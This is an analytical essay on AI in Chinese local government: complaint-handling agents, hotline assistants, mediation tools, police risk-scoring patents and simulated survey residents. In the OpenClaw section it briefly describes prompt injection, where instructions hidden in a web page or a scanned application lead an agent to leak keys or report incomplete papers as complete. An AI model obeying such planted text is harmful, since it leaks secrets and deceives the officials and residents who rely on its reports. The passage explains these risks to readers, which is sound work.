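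The guardian answers to the department. This matters little when an applicant and the office both want a correct licence, but the complaint analysis is also meant to find weak procedures, and some of those will be the department's own. A guardian could delete an embarrassing finding and still comply with the rule that a person must confirm the output. The residents whose complaints were analysed would notice the change only if they saw the agent's draft.

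### The warnings about OpenClaw

On 11 March 2026, within a week of Futian's launch, Reuters reported that other government agencies and state-owned firms had warned employees not to install OpenClaw on office devices, citing two people familiar with the matter. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* calls this a ban in its headline, but the article describes a warning. It also reports security guidelines from the industry ministry's vulnerability database and a separate warning from the central bank. According to heise online's *AI bot hype in China*, the national cybersecurity centre also advised authorities, state firms and banks against installing OpenClaw on work devices, and staff who already used it at work had to report it.

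The central government was worried about OpenClaw's broad permissions and weak default settings. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that read the page might follow them and leak passwords or keys. Meanwhile, some local governments were subsidising the software's use. Longgang, another district of Shenzhen, announced free help with installing it, and a high-tech zone in Wuxi proposed support of up to 5 million yuan, Chen reports.

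These warnings concern staff who install OpenClaw themselves. They don't mention Futian's system, which uses a different engine and runs on a government network under a contract. But a closed network removes only part of the risk, because the agent reads material that the public sends in. An applicant could hide an instruction in a scanned document for the agent to report all seven papers as complete. A guardian would probably catch this if they opened the papers instead of reading only the report.

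Reports on version 2.0's performance are still mostly favourable and rely on the district's own information. 宋 and colleagues describe no faults but give no error rate for the new version, which the district would need to keep its promise to expand only after confirming reliability. Wider enthusiasm for OpenClaw in China has cooled, and by September 2026 the United States had more copies in use than China, according to *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026).

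### A flood program for 20 yuan

An official in Miyun, a district of Beijing, built a small flood-control program much more cheaply. The official bought access to a large model, used it to help write the code, and finished within about a month for just over 20 yuan, about three US dollars. The program covers rainfall, places at risk of landslides and similar disasters, and the relocation of residents across the district, People's Daily Online reports. The price presumably excludes the official's own time.

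In Futian, the district chose the tasks, a contractor built the agent and a guardian checks its output. In Miyun, the official who needed the tool decided what it should do, and could change it after a night of heavy rain without a new contract. The AI helped write the program, a smaller role than handling a case from start to finish. Because the official built a program rather than a model, the national limits on local model-building don't clearly prohibit it, although buying access to an outside model may not comply with them.

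Local control has its own problems. People's Daily Online warns that making these systems easier to build doesn't make them safer, and mentions data breaches and unclear accountability. A coding mistake could leave a household off the relocation list, and if the official changes jobs, nobody else may know how to fix it. Futian's rules at least require a named person to answer for each system.

The official's goal may also differ from the resident's. Most people in the path of a flood want a warning and a way out, but a farmer may refuse to leave his animals when the office wants everyone on the list moved. The farmer has to rely on the official who wrote the program to think of adding a field for such cases.

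## AI that answers and sorts residents' complaints

Futian's agent analyses complaints in batches, often long after residents make them. Other local governments use AI when a complaint arrives, so it can affect what happens to the person complaining. People's Daily Online reports that in Suqian's Suyu district, the chat-group assistants that sort residents' opinions for grid workers also answer, at any hour, common questions about matters such as social security and school enrolment.

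### From message to closed case

A full system has to interpret each message, answer it if it can, classify and rank what is left, send it to someone and eventually close the case. Interpreting messages is hard because residents write the way they talk. "Water from upstairs again" could mean a burst pipe, a feud or a plumber who never came. Language models interpret such messages much better than older keyword-matching software.

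The system typically searches a store of approved documents for passages close in meaning to the question, and the model writes a reply from them. Hangzhou's 12345 hotline has offered an assistant built on DeepSeek's technology through a local news app since April 2025. When a Ms Li asked how to get an annual park pass online, the assistant named two apps that accept applications, told her that first-time applicants must go in person, and gave her the addresses.

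郑 reports that residents asked this assistant 62,314 questions in 2025, that it answered 59,370, and that its answers were 95.2 per cent accurate. But 59,370 is about 95.3 per cent of 62,314, so the "accuracy" may be the share of questions that got an answer rather than the share of answers that were right. The number of questions is also small for Hangzhou, at less than 1 per cent of the contacts the hotline handled in 2024.

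Messages that need action are then classified. In Xinyang, grid workers upload a photograph and a short description of a problem. A model identifies the type of incident and an algorithm picks the responsible department. 卢 and 李 report that simple matters then go straight to urban management, the police or another office. The category determines whether the property manager, a mediator or the police respond to a leaking ceiling.

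Some cases begin without a complaint. In Yingzhou district of Fuyang, Anhui province, AI cameras look for unauthorised street vendors, and a loudspeaker plays a message asking them to move. If they stay, the system assigns the case to nearby urban management officers. The vendor may also be a resident, but the case initially includes only the office's account.

Local governments mostly advertise the next step, dispatch. Liaoning province connected DeepSeek to its 12345 hotline, and in March 2025 the provincial newspaper claimed that complaints were reaching the right departments more efficiently. The Jamestown Foundation, which cites the claim, suspects that some local experiments with DeepSeek are more symbolic than substantive. The gain is believable, but the claim comes without figures. Beijing takes an average of 3.7 minutes to dispatch a call after receiving it, according to two researchers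 at Renmin University writing for the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). At that speed, accuracy matters more than getting faster, since a department that receives a complaint meant for another may leave it for days.

Offices can mean very different things by closing a case. On 25 November 2025 a public bicycle station in Hangzhou stopped working, and a resident reported it through the app. The system classified the problem as needing a person on site and sent the report directly to the bicycle company, which restored the power by the next day. Another resident warned that bricks were falling from a school wall. The school removed the loose pieces and left the repair for later. When a third resident complained about delivery vans blocking a junction, the community replied that staff had looked at the problem and would talk to the departments concerned. 郑 presents all three as examples of quick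 response, and a system that counted only replies would count them as equally successful.

### Advisers and mediators

Some offices also use AI to help resolve disputes. Jinhulu, a subdistrict of Qingdao in Shandong province, runs its own DeepSeek model as a legal adviser, community facilitator and psychological counsellor. China Daily's *AI empowers smarter governance, safer communities* credits the model with a significant part in resolving local disputes, but does not report how many were resolved or on what terms.

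Different people usually do these jobs because their duties conflict. A legal adviser should tell a client when to refuse an offer, whereas a mediator hopes both sides will accept one. A counsellor hears things that neither the other side nor the mediator should know. If a tenant told the model that she was terrified of going to court, and the same model later suggested terms to her and her landlord, her fear could cost her money. The subdistrict could prevent this by keeping the roles and their records separate. It could instead let only staff use the model, but then the tenant would have no adviser of her own.

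Police in Nanchang used DeepSeek to look up legal provisions while mediating a family's dispute over housing, according to the Jamestown Foundation. This more modest use is easier to defend because each side can check whether a provision exists and applies.

Local officials often call such tools "AI social workers", although many of them assist human social workers and never speak to a resident. Several communities in Zhanyi, a district in Yunnan province, are trying one called Xiaojing, or "Little Whale", which they acquired through a partnership with Shanghai. *智助基层添活力 沪滇同心促交融* (杨 and 罗, 2026), an article from the district's own media outlet, describes how mediators use it. The mediators enter the type of dispute, what each side wants, what they have already tried and their goal. The assistant suggests relevant laws, ways to talk to the parties, departments to involve and steps to prevent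 a repeat. The mediators check the legal points and then meet the parties face to face.

The most important entry is probably the goal. In a quarrel over property fees, a mediator could enter "get the homeowners to pay", "get the company to repair the lift" or "find terms that both accept". The assistant would propose a different plan for each, from the same facts. The homeowners would meet a well-prepared mediator without knowing which goal the mediator had entered. Showing both sides the goal before the meeting would take almost no effort.

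Zhanyi district is also using Xiaojing to build the Party's policy of ethnic unity into community work. When communities revised their residents' compacts, which are local codes of conduct, the assistant put stiff clauses into plain language and added passages on ethnic unity. Residents had sent in opinions and still discussed the text, and the communities kept their legal review, but an assistant that the district uses to promote ethnic unity had helped word the text they discussed.

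Xiaojing also turns workers' spoken notes from home visits into records that list what needs doing and who is responsible. This could help an old person who needs a meal service, because a named person now has to answer for the request. Workers pay particular attention to ethnic minority residents and migrants, and one community uses AI to keep its records of both groups up to date. Workers can use the same records to provide services or to supervise residents more closely.

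### How Beijing scores the work

Beijing judges its offices by three rates: response (whether the office got back to the resident), resolution (whether it solved the problem) and satisfaction (whether the resident was content). The city ranks all 343 subdistricts and townships on the results. The Beijing Municipal Government (2026) presents the scoring as encouragement for Party committees and governments.

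Officials evidently care about the rankings. In February 2023 Beijing E-Town, a development zone, announced that its Ronghua and Boxing subdistricts had come first nine times in the 12 evaluations of 2022. The zone's average resolution rate had risen by almost ten percentage points in a year, to 96.2 per cent, according to China Daily's *Immediate response to complaints* (2023). A city official said in the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Swift Response to Public Complaints' promotes grassroots governance* (2024) that the citywide resolution rate had risen from 53 to 97 per cent over six years, and satisfaction from 65 to 97.3 per cent.

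The researchers writing for CGTN argue that public ranking forces departments to produce results rather than comply symbolically. They may be partly right. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025) shows that requests to the hotline grew by 12.9 per cent in 2024, to 24.195 million. People are unlikely to keep calling a line that never helps. However, an office can also raise its rates by concentrating on easy cases or by pressing residents for a good rating, and the city's figures can't show whether higher rates come from these tactics or from real improvement.

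In a 2013 survey of people in 29 provincial capitals who had complained or made suggestions to local government, 54.8 per cent said the government had helped to resolve their problem. That is close to Beijing's starting point in 2019 and well below the later 97 per cent. The comparison is loose because the questions and cities differ, but it suggests that the early figure was realistic and that the later one needs an outside check. Even at a resolution rate of 97.3 per cent, the latest the researchers give, roughly 675,000 of the 25 million or so requests that Beijing received in 2025 would be unresolved.

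Scoring by rates also makes every case count the same. If an office can fix 30 street lamps in the time it takes to settle one wage dispute, it gains 30 solved cases by leaving the dispute until last. A tired clerk might do this occasionally, but a sorting model tuned to the resolution rate would do it routinely, without being told to. Beijing plans an AI agent for its hotline, along with an "urban sentiment index", so the city will soon have to decide what the agent should maximise.

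### An illustrative example: three complaints in a queue

Suppose that three complaints arrive together. A resident smells gas on a staircase, another can't sleep because of a noisy neighbour, and a group of 40 workers hasn't received its wages. The office gives each complaint marks out of ten for harm to residents (H), benefit to the office's ranking (R) and risk of protest (P), and calculates a weighted score:

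score = (weight on harm × H) + (weight on ranking × R) + (weight on protest × P)

The marks below are invented. The noise complaint gets a high mark for ranking because a quick visit could close it and earn a good rating, while the wage dispute is slow and counts as only one case. The weights add up to 1, and in each of the last three columns one concern has a weight of 0.8 and the others have 0.1 each.

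| Complaint | H | R | P | Score if harm comes first | Score if ranking comes first | Score if protest comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas leak | 10 | 6 | 2 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Noisy neighbour | 2 | 9 | 1 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 40 unpaid workers | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 8.1 |

An office that cares most about harm handles the gas leak first, then the workers' wage complaint, then the noise complaint. One that cares most about its ranking handles the noise first and the wages last. One most concerned about protest handles the wages first, ahead of the gas leak.

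Even moderate weights can produce a bad order. With the weight on protest held at 0.1, the noise complaint ranks above the gas leak once the weight on harm falls below about 0.24. A hotline should have a fixed rule that sends gas leaks to the emergency services at once, whatever their score. But few complaints are as clear as a gas leak, so most would still be ranked by the weighted sum.

The protest weighting helps the 40 workers if a labour inspector gets their case first, but it would do nothing for one worker with the same unpaid wages. If that worker scored 6 for harm, 3 for ranking and only 1 for protest, the total would be 1.7, below the score for the noisy neighbour. The police could also respond to the 40 workers' high score before the inspector does. An office therefore needs to decide who responds to a high score, as well as how to calculate it.

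An explicit formula at least lets people dispute the weights. If an office instead asks a language model which complaint is most urgent, the model still weighs these concerns against each other, but no one can tell from its answer how much weight each one got. Publishing a formula and a few test cases would be considerably better.

### What a model could learn from past replies

An office might also train a model on its old cases, so that new complaints get the priority that staff used to give similar ones. Whatever influenced how staff ranked complaints would then also affect the model's rankings, so they would not necessarily be neutral.

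The best evidence on what makes local governments respond to requests comes from a field experiment reported in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016). The researchers posted on the web forums of 2,103 Chinese county governments, 73 per cent of all counties, asking for help in obtaining Dibao, a cash benefit for people whose income falls below a locally set level. Within each prefecture, they assigned counties at random to one of four versions of the post. One was a plain request. The others added a vague threat of collective action, a threat to tell higher levels of government, or a claim to be a loyal, long-standing Party member. They checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days.

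About a third of counties answered the plain request. Either threat raised the reply rate by 8 to 10 percentage points, which made counties 30 to 35 per cent more responsive. Claiming Party loyalty had no clear effect. China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens* gives the rates for each version:

| Version of the request | Any reply (%) | Reply visible to the public (%) | Reply with detailed information (%) |
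|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23.15 | 15.34 | 12.7 |
| Threat of collective action | 30.82 | 23.29 | 18.6 |
| Threat to tell superiors | 29.99 | 19.11 | 16.9 |
| Claim of Party loyalty | 26.46 | 18.52 | 13.0 |

These rates are lower than the paper's "one-third", probably because they also count the 27 per cent of counties where the researchers could not post. One-third of the other 73 per cent is about 24 per cent, close to the 23.15 per cent in the table. The order of the four versions is the same either way. The threat of collective action also led more counties to reply in public, but Chen and colleagues did not find that effect for the threat to tell superiors.

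Suppose a county trained a model on these exchanges to predict which requests its staff would answer, and ranked new requests by that prediction. If two families with the same income asked for the same benefit, the one that mentioned bringing its neighbours to the county office would tend to rank higher, even though no one had designed the model to reward threats. The other family might need the money more, but the old replies contain little information about need.

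Residents who learned that a threat could move their message up the queue would have a reason to make one. This is risky because the system also watches for people who might protest, and the threat could put the resident on a list.

The experiment is a limited guide to today's hotlines because it took place more than a decade ago, concerned one benefit and measured replies, not whether anyone received money. Beijing's scoring came later and may have changed how staff there respond to plain requests. Still, the behaviour in the experiment makes sense for officials who fear both unrest and their superiors, and it probably persists.

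An office could also use this design to test a sorting model at little expense. It could write a hundred ordinary complaints, add a threat to a copy of each, and compare the rankings. If the copies with threats regularly ranked higher, the office would know that the model had learned to favour threats. It could then train the model on judgements of harm made by people who had not seen the threats. Inspectors from a higher office could run the same test without using any resident's data.

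### What residents gain

The strongest argument for these systems is that the alternatives can work badly. In 2024 Hangzhou's operators missed about one in ten calls from people who wanted to speak to a person. 郑 reports that the average operator handled 320 more calls than the year before and that the city had no extra money for staff. An assistant that answers a question about park passes at midnight helps the person who asked, and it may free an operator for someone with a harder problem.

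Xiaojing has also made explanations of policy more consistent in Zhanyi. Grid workers used to explain the same policy differently, and some residents made wasted trips as a result. Xiaojing now reduces each policy to four points: who qualifies, how to apply, what to bring and whom to see. Staff also spend less time tidying up notes. They check the original text when an answer concerns the level of a subsidy or policy on ethnic minorities. They need to keep doing this even when they are busy, because a shared mistake would reach everyone at once.

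Residents may benefit most from having their complaints recorded. In the counties that Chen and colleagues studied, an information office received online complaints, answered them or passed them to departments, and reported to the county's leaders, who could see a complaint about themselves before anyone above them did. Such a complaint is much harder to lose when a city-run hotline logs every call within minutes. Residents in the experiment gained an advantage by threatening to tell superiors, and the hotline gives everyone some of that advantage without the threat. This works only if the local office cannot delete the complaint, quietly move it to a harmless category or close it without asking the resident.

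Complaint records can also lead to changes that no single complaint would bring about. Since 2021 Beijing has used complaint data to pick recurring problems for special attention. The researchers writing for CGTN count more than 70 such problems and over 500 policy measures. The topics for 2026 include social insurance and nursing homes. Hangzhou uses AI to write regular reports on complaint trends for its Party and government leaders. A resident with an unpopular or unusual problem will gain less from this, since one complaint hardly shows up in a trend.

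There is much less evidence that AI itself has improved residents' lives. Beijing's big rise in complaint resolution came before its planned agent, and Hangzhou and Xinyang mainly count messages. One of the few measured changes for callers came from removing automation. In early 2023, Huaibei, a city in Anhui, began dropping the voice menu from its 12345 line so that callers reached a person directly. People's Daily reports that the average time to connect fell from 22 seconds to 5. Monthly calls rose from about 24,000 in January to 29,000 in March, and the city has since increased its operators from 57 to 68.

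Part of that rise may be seasonal, because the Spring Festival holiday fell in January that year. But the hotline's director, Xiao Xuesong, said some people had found the menu too difficult and given up. A good AI assistant might suit those callers better than a numbered menu, though a bad one could make them give up again. Huaibei reports that it gave feedback on time in 100 per cent of its 580,000 cases in 2025. It could have reported the same rate with the old menu, because callers who hang up before speaking aren't recorded as cases.

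## AI that flags residents as risks

The hotline systems in Hangzhou and Beijing rank complaints, but Chinese universities, police academies and companies have also designed systems that rank residents by how likely they are to cause trouble. In February 2026 the China Media Project published a collection of patents for such systems, most of them from 2025. A patent's owner may never build the invention, so the collection is better evidence of what designers think officials want than of what officials use.

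### Three designs for early warning

In December 2025, the Fujian Police Academy, which answers directly to the provincial government, released a design for an AI system to spot crowds that could become "mass incidents", an official term that covers protests, strikes and riots. The system would take in sound from sensors, camera footage and official reports, and warn the police as soon as an incident started to develop. If it missed one, it would review the recordings to improve. Unless it also learned from false alarms, it would probably become more sensitive and flag more harmless crowds. It would also give the police the same early warning of a peaceful demonstration as of a riot.

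A patent from Guizhou Normal University, from August 2025, describes a system for assessing individuals. A language model would read reports on a person's "personality traits", "long-term emotional states" and "degree of exposure to negative cultural influences", and use them to predict "social governance incidents". The patent doesn't specify how anyone would collect data on negative cultural influences. The assessment also covers criminal records, drug use, serious mental illness and tense family relationships. The China Media Project points out that a family may be tense because one member is abusive. The system could therefore give a woman a higher danger rating because her husband beats her.

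The third design, from the Southwestern University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing, is specifically for petitioners, who seek redress from higher authorities. Sensors and cameras in the places where residents meet officials would detect strong emotion in voices and faces and alert the police. Under what the patent calls "Life Observations", the system also treats petitioners as high risk if they have posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, gone more than a year without steady work, or reportedly not left home for at least seven days. Being homeless or having no social security also counts.

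A person could meet several of these criteria because of the wrong they are complaining about. A shopkeeper who lost her premises to an unlawful demolition may well have had no steady work for a year. The emotion sensors have a similar problem, since people who have waited years for an answer are often angry when they meet an official. The Chinese legal scholar 黄 (2023) warned in *行政治理中的情感计算技术应用及其风险预防* that emotion recognition may be too imprecise for government work, and that it could violate basic rights and expand state power.

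### How a score is put together

A risk-scoring system first links each person's records from different sources. It then turns each record into a number or a yes-or-no answer, combines these, and sends an alert if the result passes a threshold. The simplest method is to flag anyone who meets at least one criterion. Another is to give each criterion points and flag anyone whose total is high enough. The Chongqing criteria could work either way, and the choice greatly affects who is flagged.

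If each of the five "Life Observations" applied to 5 per cent of petitioners, independently of the others, a system that required at least one would flag about 23 per cent of petitioners (1 − 0.95⁵). A system that required at least two would flag about 2 per cent. In practice the criteria overlap. Someone who loses a job may also lose social security and stop going out, so a points system could count one misfortune three times.

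Someone also has to set the threshold for flagging a resident. Officials may be punished for missing a protest but probably not for flagging a harmless resident, so the office has a reason to set the threshold low, whatever the designers intended.

### An illustrative example: how many alarms are false?

Even a fairly accurate system will mostly flag harmless people if real danger is rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 residents is a real danger to others, so a subdistrict of 100,000 people has 100 of them. The share of flagged residents who are dangerous is:

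(b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of all residents who are dangerous, h is the share of dangerous residents the system catches, and f is the share of harmless residents it flags. The accuracy figures below are invented.

| System | Dangerous residents flagged | Harmless residents flagged | Share of flagged residents who are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 98% |
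| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 999 | 91% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | about 100 | 53% |

If a grid worker were responsible for 1,000 people, the first system would flag about 50 of them, and on average one of those 50 would be dangerous. The worker could not tell which one from the flag alone.

The Chongqing system covers only petitioners, among whom danger might be more common. If 1 in 50 petitioners were dangerous, the first system would flag 67 out of every 1,000, and 49 of those (73 per cent) would be harmless. Doctors accept similar error rates in some screening tests because a second test follows and a false alarm does limited damage. Early warning could work the same way if a flag led to a friendly visit and a careful second look, but a false alarm does much more damage if it leads to detention.

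Xinjiang, where the authorities detained Uyghurs on a mass scale, shows how much harm such flagging can do. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday, Nureli Abliz, a former government engineer there, says surveillance systems flagged thousands of people for detention even when they had committed no crime. *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), says early versions of the region's police platform wrongly classified some people as "high risk", and officers had orders to follow it without question. Neighbourhood risk scores elsewhere in China are far less severe than mass detention, but ordering officials not to question the software would be dangerous anywhere.

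### What the police have bought

The closest confirmed match to the Chongqing design is in Tianjin, a city near Beijing. In 2022 its police bought software from Hikvision, a surveillance company, that scores petitioners on how likely they are to travel to Beijing. A New York Times investigation, republished in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *'An Invisible Cage'*, describes the procurement document. The software draws on petitioners' family and social relationships, past trips and personal situation. Officers can describe their temperament as "paranoid", "meticulous" or "short tempered". The document also specifies that the system should raise the risk level of people who "have low social status or went through a major tragedy".

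The base-rate problem may be smaller here, because many petitioners do try to reach Beijing. But greater accuracy wouldn't help petitioners, because the software predicts trips to complain rather than violence, and a correct prediction lets local officials stop the complaint from arriving. The procurement document confirms the purchase and the scoring rules but not how well the scores work. The police planned to use the data to train machine-learning models later, so the first version may have been a fairly simple points system.

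Authorities outside Tianjin also wanted files on individuals. The Taipei Times (2022) reports that Reuters reviewed 50 procurement documents for systems that build and automatically update such files, and found winning bids for more than half. The buyers ranged from regional police departments to a Party office for a single neighbourhood. Experts told Reuters that bureaucracy and cost could leave the systems fragmented. In more than 100 documents, the New York Times found lists of "key persons", who included petitioners, drug users and people with mental illness. In Zhouning, a rural county in Fujian, police placed nine of 439 new cameras outside the homes of people with mental illness.

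There is also some evidence of what happens after an alert. In 2020 police in southern China reported that they had refused a woman permission to join her husband in Hong Kong after software marked the marriage as suspicious. They had first investigated and concluded that the marriage was fake, so a person made the decision. Zhang Yuqiao, a 74-year-old petitioner, told The New York Times that officers come to his house whenever he turns off his phone, though he can't prove that software sends them. Associated Press (2025) reports that the government receives the train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, messages and calls of the Yang family in rural Jiangsu, whose trouble began with a land dispute. More than a dozen cameras surround their house.

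Other evidence goes beyond plans but does not confirm use. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) analyses leaked files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet censorship and monitoring systems. Its researchers discussed using language models to combine people's location histories, browsing and social ties into profiles of those deemed "harmful", and to anticipate what they might do next. By 2024 a shortage of advanced chips had pushed them towards simpler methods. Benson and Goldstein, who argue for tighter American export controls on chips, acknowledge that the system's capabilities are unclear and that its predictions may be weaker than its designers hope. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, reports that a leaked police platform from Zhangjiakou, Hebei, for tracking foreigners appears to be a demonstration version but contains real people's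 data. One journalist found a record of the 78 times she had passed a particular junction.

This doesn't confirm that any office uses the three patented designs, but it does make the Chongqing criteria look less far-fetched. Even counting inflammatory posts would require no new technology. ChinaFile's *Message Control* analysed some 3,100 official procurement notices and related documents about monitoring and managing online opinion, the earliest from 2007.

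### Crowds in Shanghai and street vendors in Fuyang

Ryan and colleagues provide the best evidence on systems that connect neighbourhoods to the police. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded their report, but they rely mostly on Chinese tenders, police announcements and state media, which makes their account easier to check. They warn that officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate what the technology can do.

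Their main case is the "City Brain" of Pudong, a district of Shanghai, which tracks 150 "vital signs" such as emergency calls and waste violations. Each township has a platform below it, and communities and villages have small ones below those. In 2023 one township, Zhangjiang, ordered an AI platform from the technology company Baidu to process 2,300 video sources. The tender required it to detect illegal parking and to "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms", which can be passed up to the City Brain. The tender didn't specify what sort of crowd should trigger one. This is the purchase closest to the Fujian design, although a crowd alarm could equally be used to prevent a crush at a festival.

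More recently, in 2025, many police bureaus announced that they had adopted the language model DeepSeek, often for evaluating risk, making predictions and dispatching officers. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said their system could analyse suspects' movements and the characteristics of vehicles. Ryan and colleagues consider such uses to be at an early stage.

Shanghai's "206 System", which handles criminal cases, has a longer record. Two academics with inside access, using data from 2018 to 2021, found that it used more than 50 variables to make recommendations about arrest, bail and similar decisions. These included the severity of the alleged crime, but also the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation without fully disclosing the data, the model or its accuracy. Low status can therefore count against a suspect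 in Shanghai much as it can against a petitioner in Tianjin, and the suspect's lawyer has little information with which to challenge the recommendation.

The street cameras in Fuyang's Yingzhou district, which warn unauthorised vendors before officers come, are a much milder form of enforcement. People's Daily Online calls the warnings "gentle reminders" and says AI should make life convenient "without becoming intrusive". The system reacts to what anyone on the street can see. The vendor hears the accusation, has a chance to comply, and can argue with the officer who arrives. A mistake might embarrass a passer-by.

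The vendor still needs the income and the office still wants a clear road, but the vendor at least knows there is a dispute. Experts told The New York Times that people on "key persons" lists, by contrast, often receive no notice and rarely come off them. If Yingzhou linked each alert to a name and kept a count, loudspeaker warnings could become part of a "key persons" file. There is no sign that it does this, and a rule requiring the district to delete the footage once the road is clear would help prevent it.

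### Does the technology reduce protest?

The strongest statistical evidence comes from a study of facial recognition in China, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). *AI-tocracy* matches 9,267 reports of political unrest from 2014 to 2020, drawn from a global news database, with government purchases from 2013 to 2019 by place and date. Among nearly three million contracts, it identifies 28,023 between facial-recognition companies and public security agencies, including some "smart city" and digital urban management offices that it counts as such agencies.

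Officials in places that had more unrest in one quarter bought more facial recognition in the next. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was followed by a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. The increase came mainly after the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because places with more unrest also buy more. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, such as thunder and rain, which affects whether a city has unrest when it occurs elsewhere in China. They found that weather that usually favours unrest had less effect where the police already had more facial recognition. One standard deviation more of the technology cut the effect by about a quarter. The result was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in two of the four versions of the test, and only at the 10 per cent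 level in the other two. The reduction was larger where the authorities had also bought many high-resolution cameras.

The study repeated the test with facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no significant effect. This makes it less likely that the result simply reflects lower unrest in well-run, modern cities. But the technology was not distributed at random, so something else about the police forces that bought it could explain part of the result. The study also predates the language models in the patents, and it does not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

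Only about a quarter of the events counted as unrest were protests. The rest were "demands", such as calls for material aid or a change of policy, and "threats", such as a threat to boycott. The results were similar for all three. So the technology appears to reduce public requests to the government as well as protests, and an office might count that as success even if it had solved none of the residents' problems.

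### Early help and the criteria

The official case for early warning is that preventing harm is better than reacting to it. *Risk Early Warning for Police-Related Online Public Opinion Based on Deep Learning*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues at the China People's Police University, gives the aims of early warning as ensuring social harmony and preventing major social risks. The risk in that paper comes from online opinion about the police, which can include criticism of them. But violence is a real concern too. HRIC mentions a knife attack in Shenyang in April 2026 that killed several people. Early contact can also help someone in trouble, as it did the woman in Xiong'an whose grid worker found her a doctor.

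If early help is the aim, the criteria should identify people who need help, and the alert should go to someone who can provide it. The Chongqing criteria do fairly well on the first point:

| Criterion | Help it could lead to | Connection with violence |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days without leaving home | A welfare visit or a doctor | Weak; the person may be ill or simply private |
| A year without steady work | Job placement or a cash benefit | Weak for any one person |
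| No social security, or homeless | Enrolment, shelter | Weak for any one person |
| More than three inflammatory posts in a month | A reply to the grievance | Depends on whether a post contains a threat |
| Strong emotion when meeting officials | A break, or a different official | Possible, but ordinary anger is far more common |

Most of the criteria would be reasonable for a social worker to use, but the design uses them to label petitioners as high risk in a system that warns the police. To help, an office could refer petitioners flagged under the first three criteria to its welfare staff without a risk label, and involve the police only when someone makes an explicit threat. It could then publish how many flags led to a benefit or a medical visit, and how many led to a police visit.

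The Tianjin rules are harder to defend on these grounds. People who have been through a tragedy may need support, but the system scores them on how likely they are to travel to complain about it. Some police tenders also require a "red list" of people the software must ignore, and one from Guangdong reserves it for government officials. Officials can be violent too, so a system meant only to prevent violence would have no reason to exempt them.

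### American models in Chinese patents

The Guizhou design names OpenAI's GPT models as its "core reasoning tool". A private company in Shenzhen proposed using one of Meta's Llama models to search social media for "negative sentiment" as a sign of urban safety risks. The proposal's main examples are natural disasters and infrastructure, but the China Media Project notes that the same system could monitor political unrest. Other patents name Chinese models, including DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and iFlytek's Spark. The China Media Project thinks these are the more likely choice because they are improving and using them avoids sending data abroad.

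Of the two American companies, OpenAI would have more control. It has barred users in China since 2024, and although businesses there can still reach its models through Microsoft's cloud service, a provider can cut off a customer it discovers. Meta's Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own computers, and Meta might never learn that a police bureau was using it.

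An American model might give franker answers about Chinese politics than a Chinese one, and it might sometimes refuse to rate how dangerous a petitioner is. But an office could avoid a refusal by asking it only to summarise the case file and count how many of the criteria the petitioner meets. The petitioner would then get the same score, and the police the same alert, whichever country the model came from.

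## Simulated residents who answer surveys for real ones

Researchers at Renmin University of China have tried to predict how residents would answer if their residents' committee asked them about parking, property management or a new lift. In May 2026 they published their results, along with a system that lets a committee put such questions to simulated residents. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that average answers aren't enough for a committee, because one strong objector can turn the neighbours against a plan.

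### How the test worked

The committee of one urban community helped recruit 92 long-term residents, from their twenties to their eighties. Fieldworkers interviewed each resident for about two hours in a private room at the committee's office. Residents first described their upbringing, education, work, family life and values, in life stories averaging about 13,000 Chinese characters. They then answered 50 multiple-choice questions on nine local matters, including lifts, parking, volunteering and disputes between neighbours. Some questions asked for facts, such as whether the building has a lift, and others for opinions, such as whether a way of sharing its cost is fair.

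The researchers tested the models on the 60 residents with the fullest and clearest answers. For each resident, they gave the model the real answers to ten questions as references and had it choose one of the listed options for each of the other 40, whose answers were held out. A choice scored only if it matched the resident's.

The researchers tested 18 models with four kinds of input: the question alone, or the question with the life story, the reference answers, or both. Adding the life story raised accuracy by an average of 5.6 percentage points without reference answers and 3.1 points with them. GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, had the best result, at 49.7 per cent. GPT-5 reached 47.7 per cent, and random guessing would score about 21 per cent.

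The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to do the job cheaply. They used LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. In each training exercise, the model predicted one reference answer from the life story and some of the same resident's other reference answers. The number of other answers grew from one to nine during training, so the model learned first to use the life story and later to look for consistency between answers. It scored 51.6 per cent on the held-out questions. Running the full test cost 0.41 yuan, compared with 6.54 for GLM-5 and 38.12 for GPT-4.1.

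### How much the life stories add

The small model's lead of 1.9 points is probably slightly overstated. The researchers compared 720 combinations of settings and kept the one that scored best on the held-out questions, so its score may partly reflect a chance fit to those questions.

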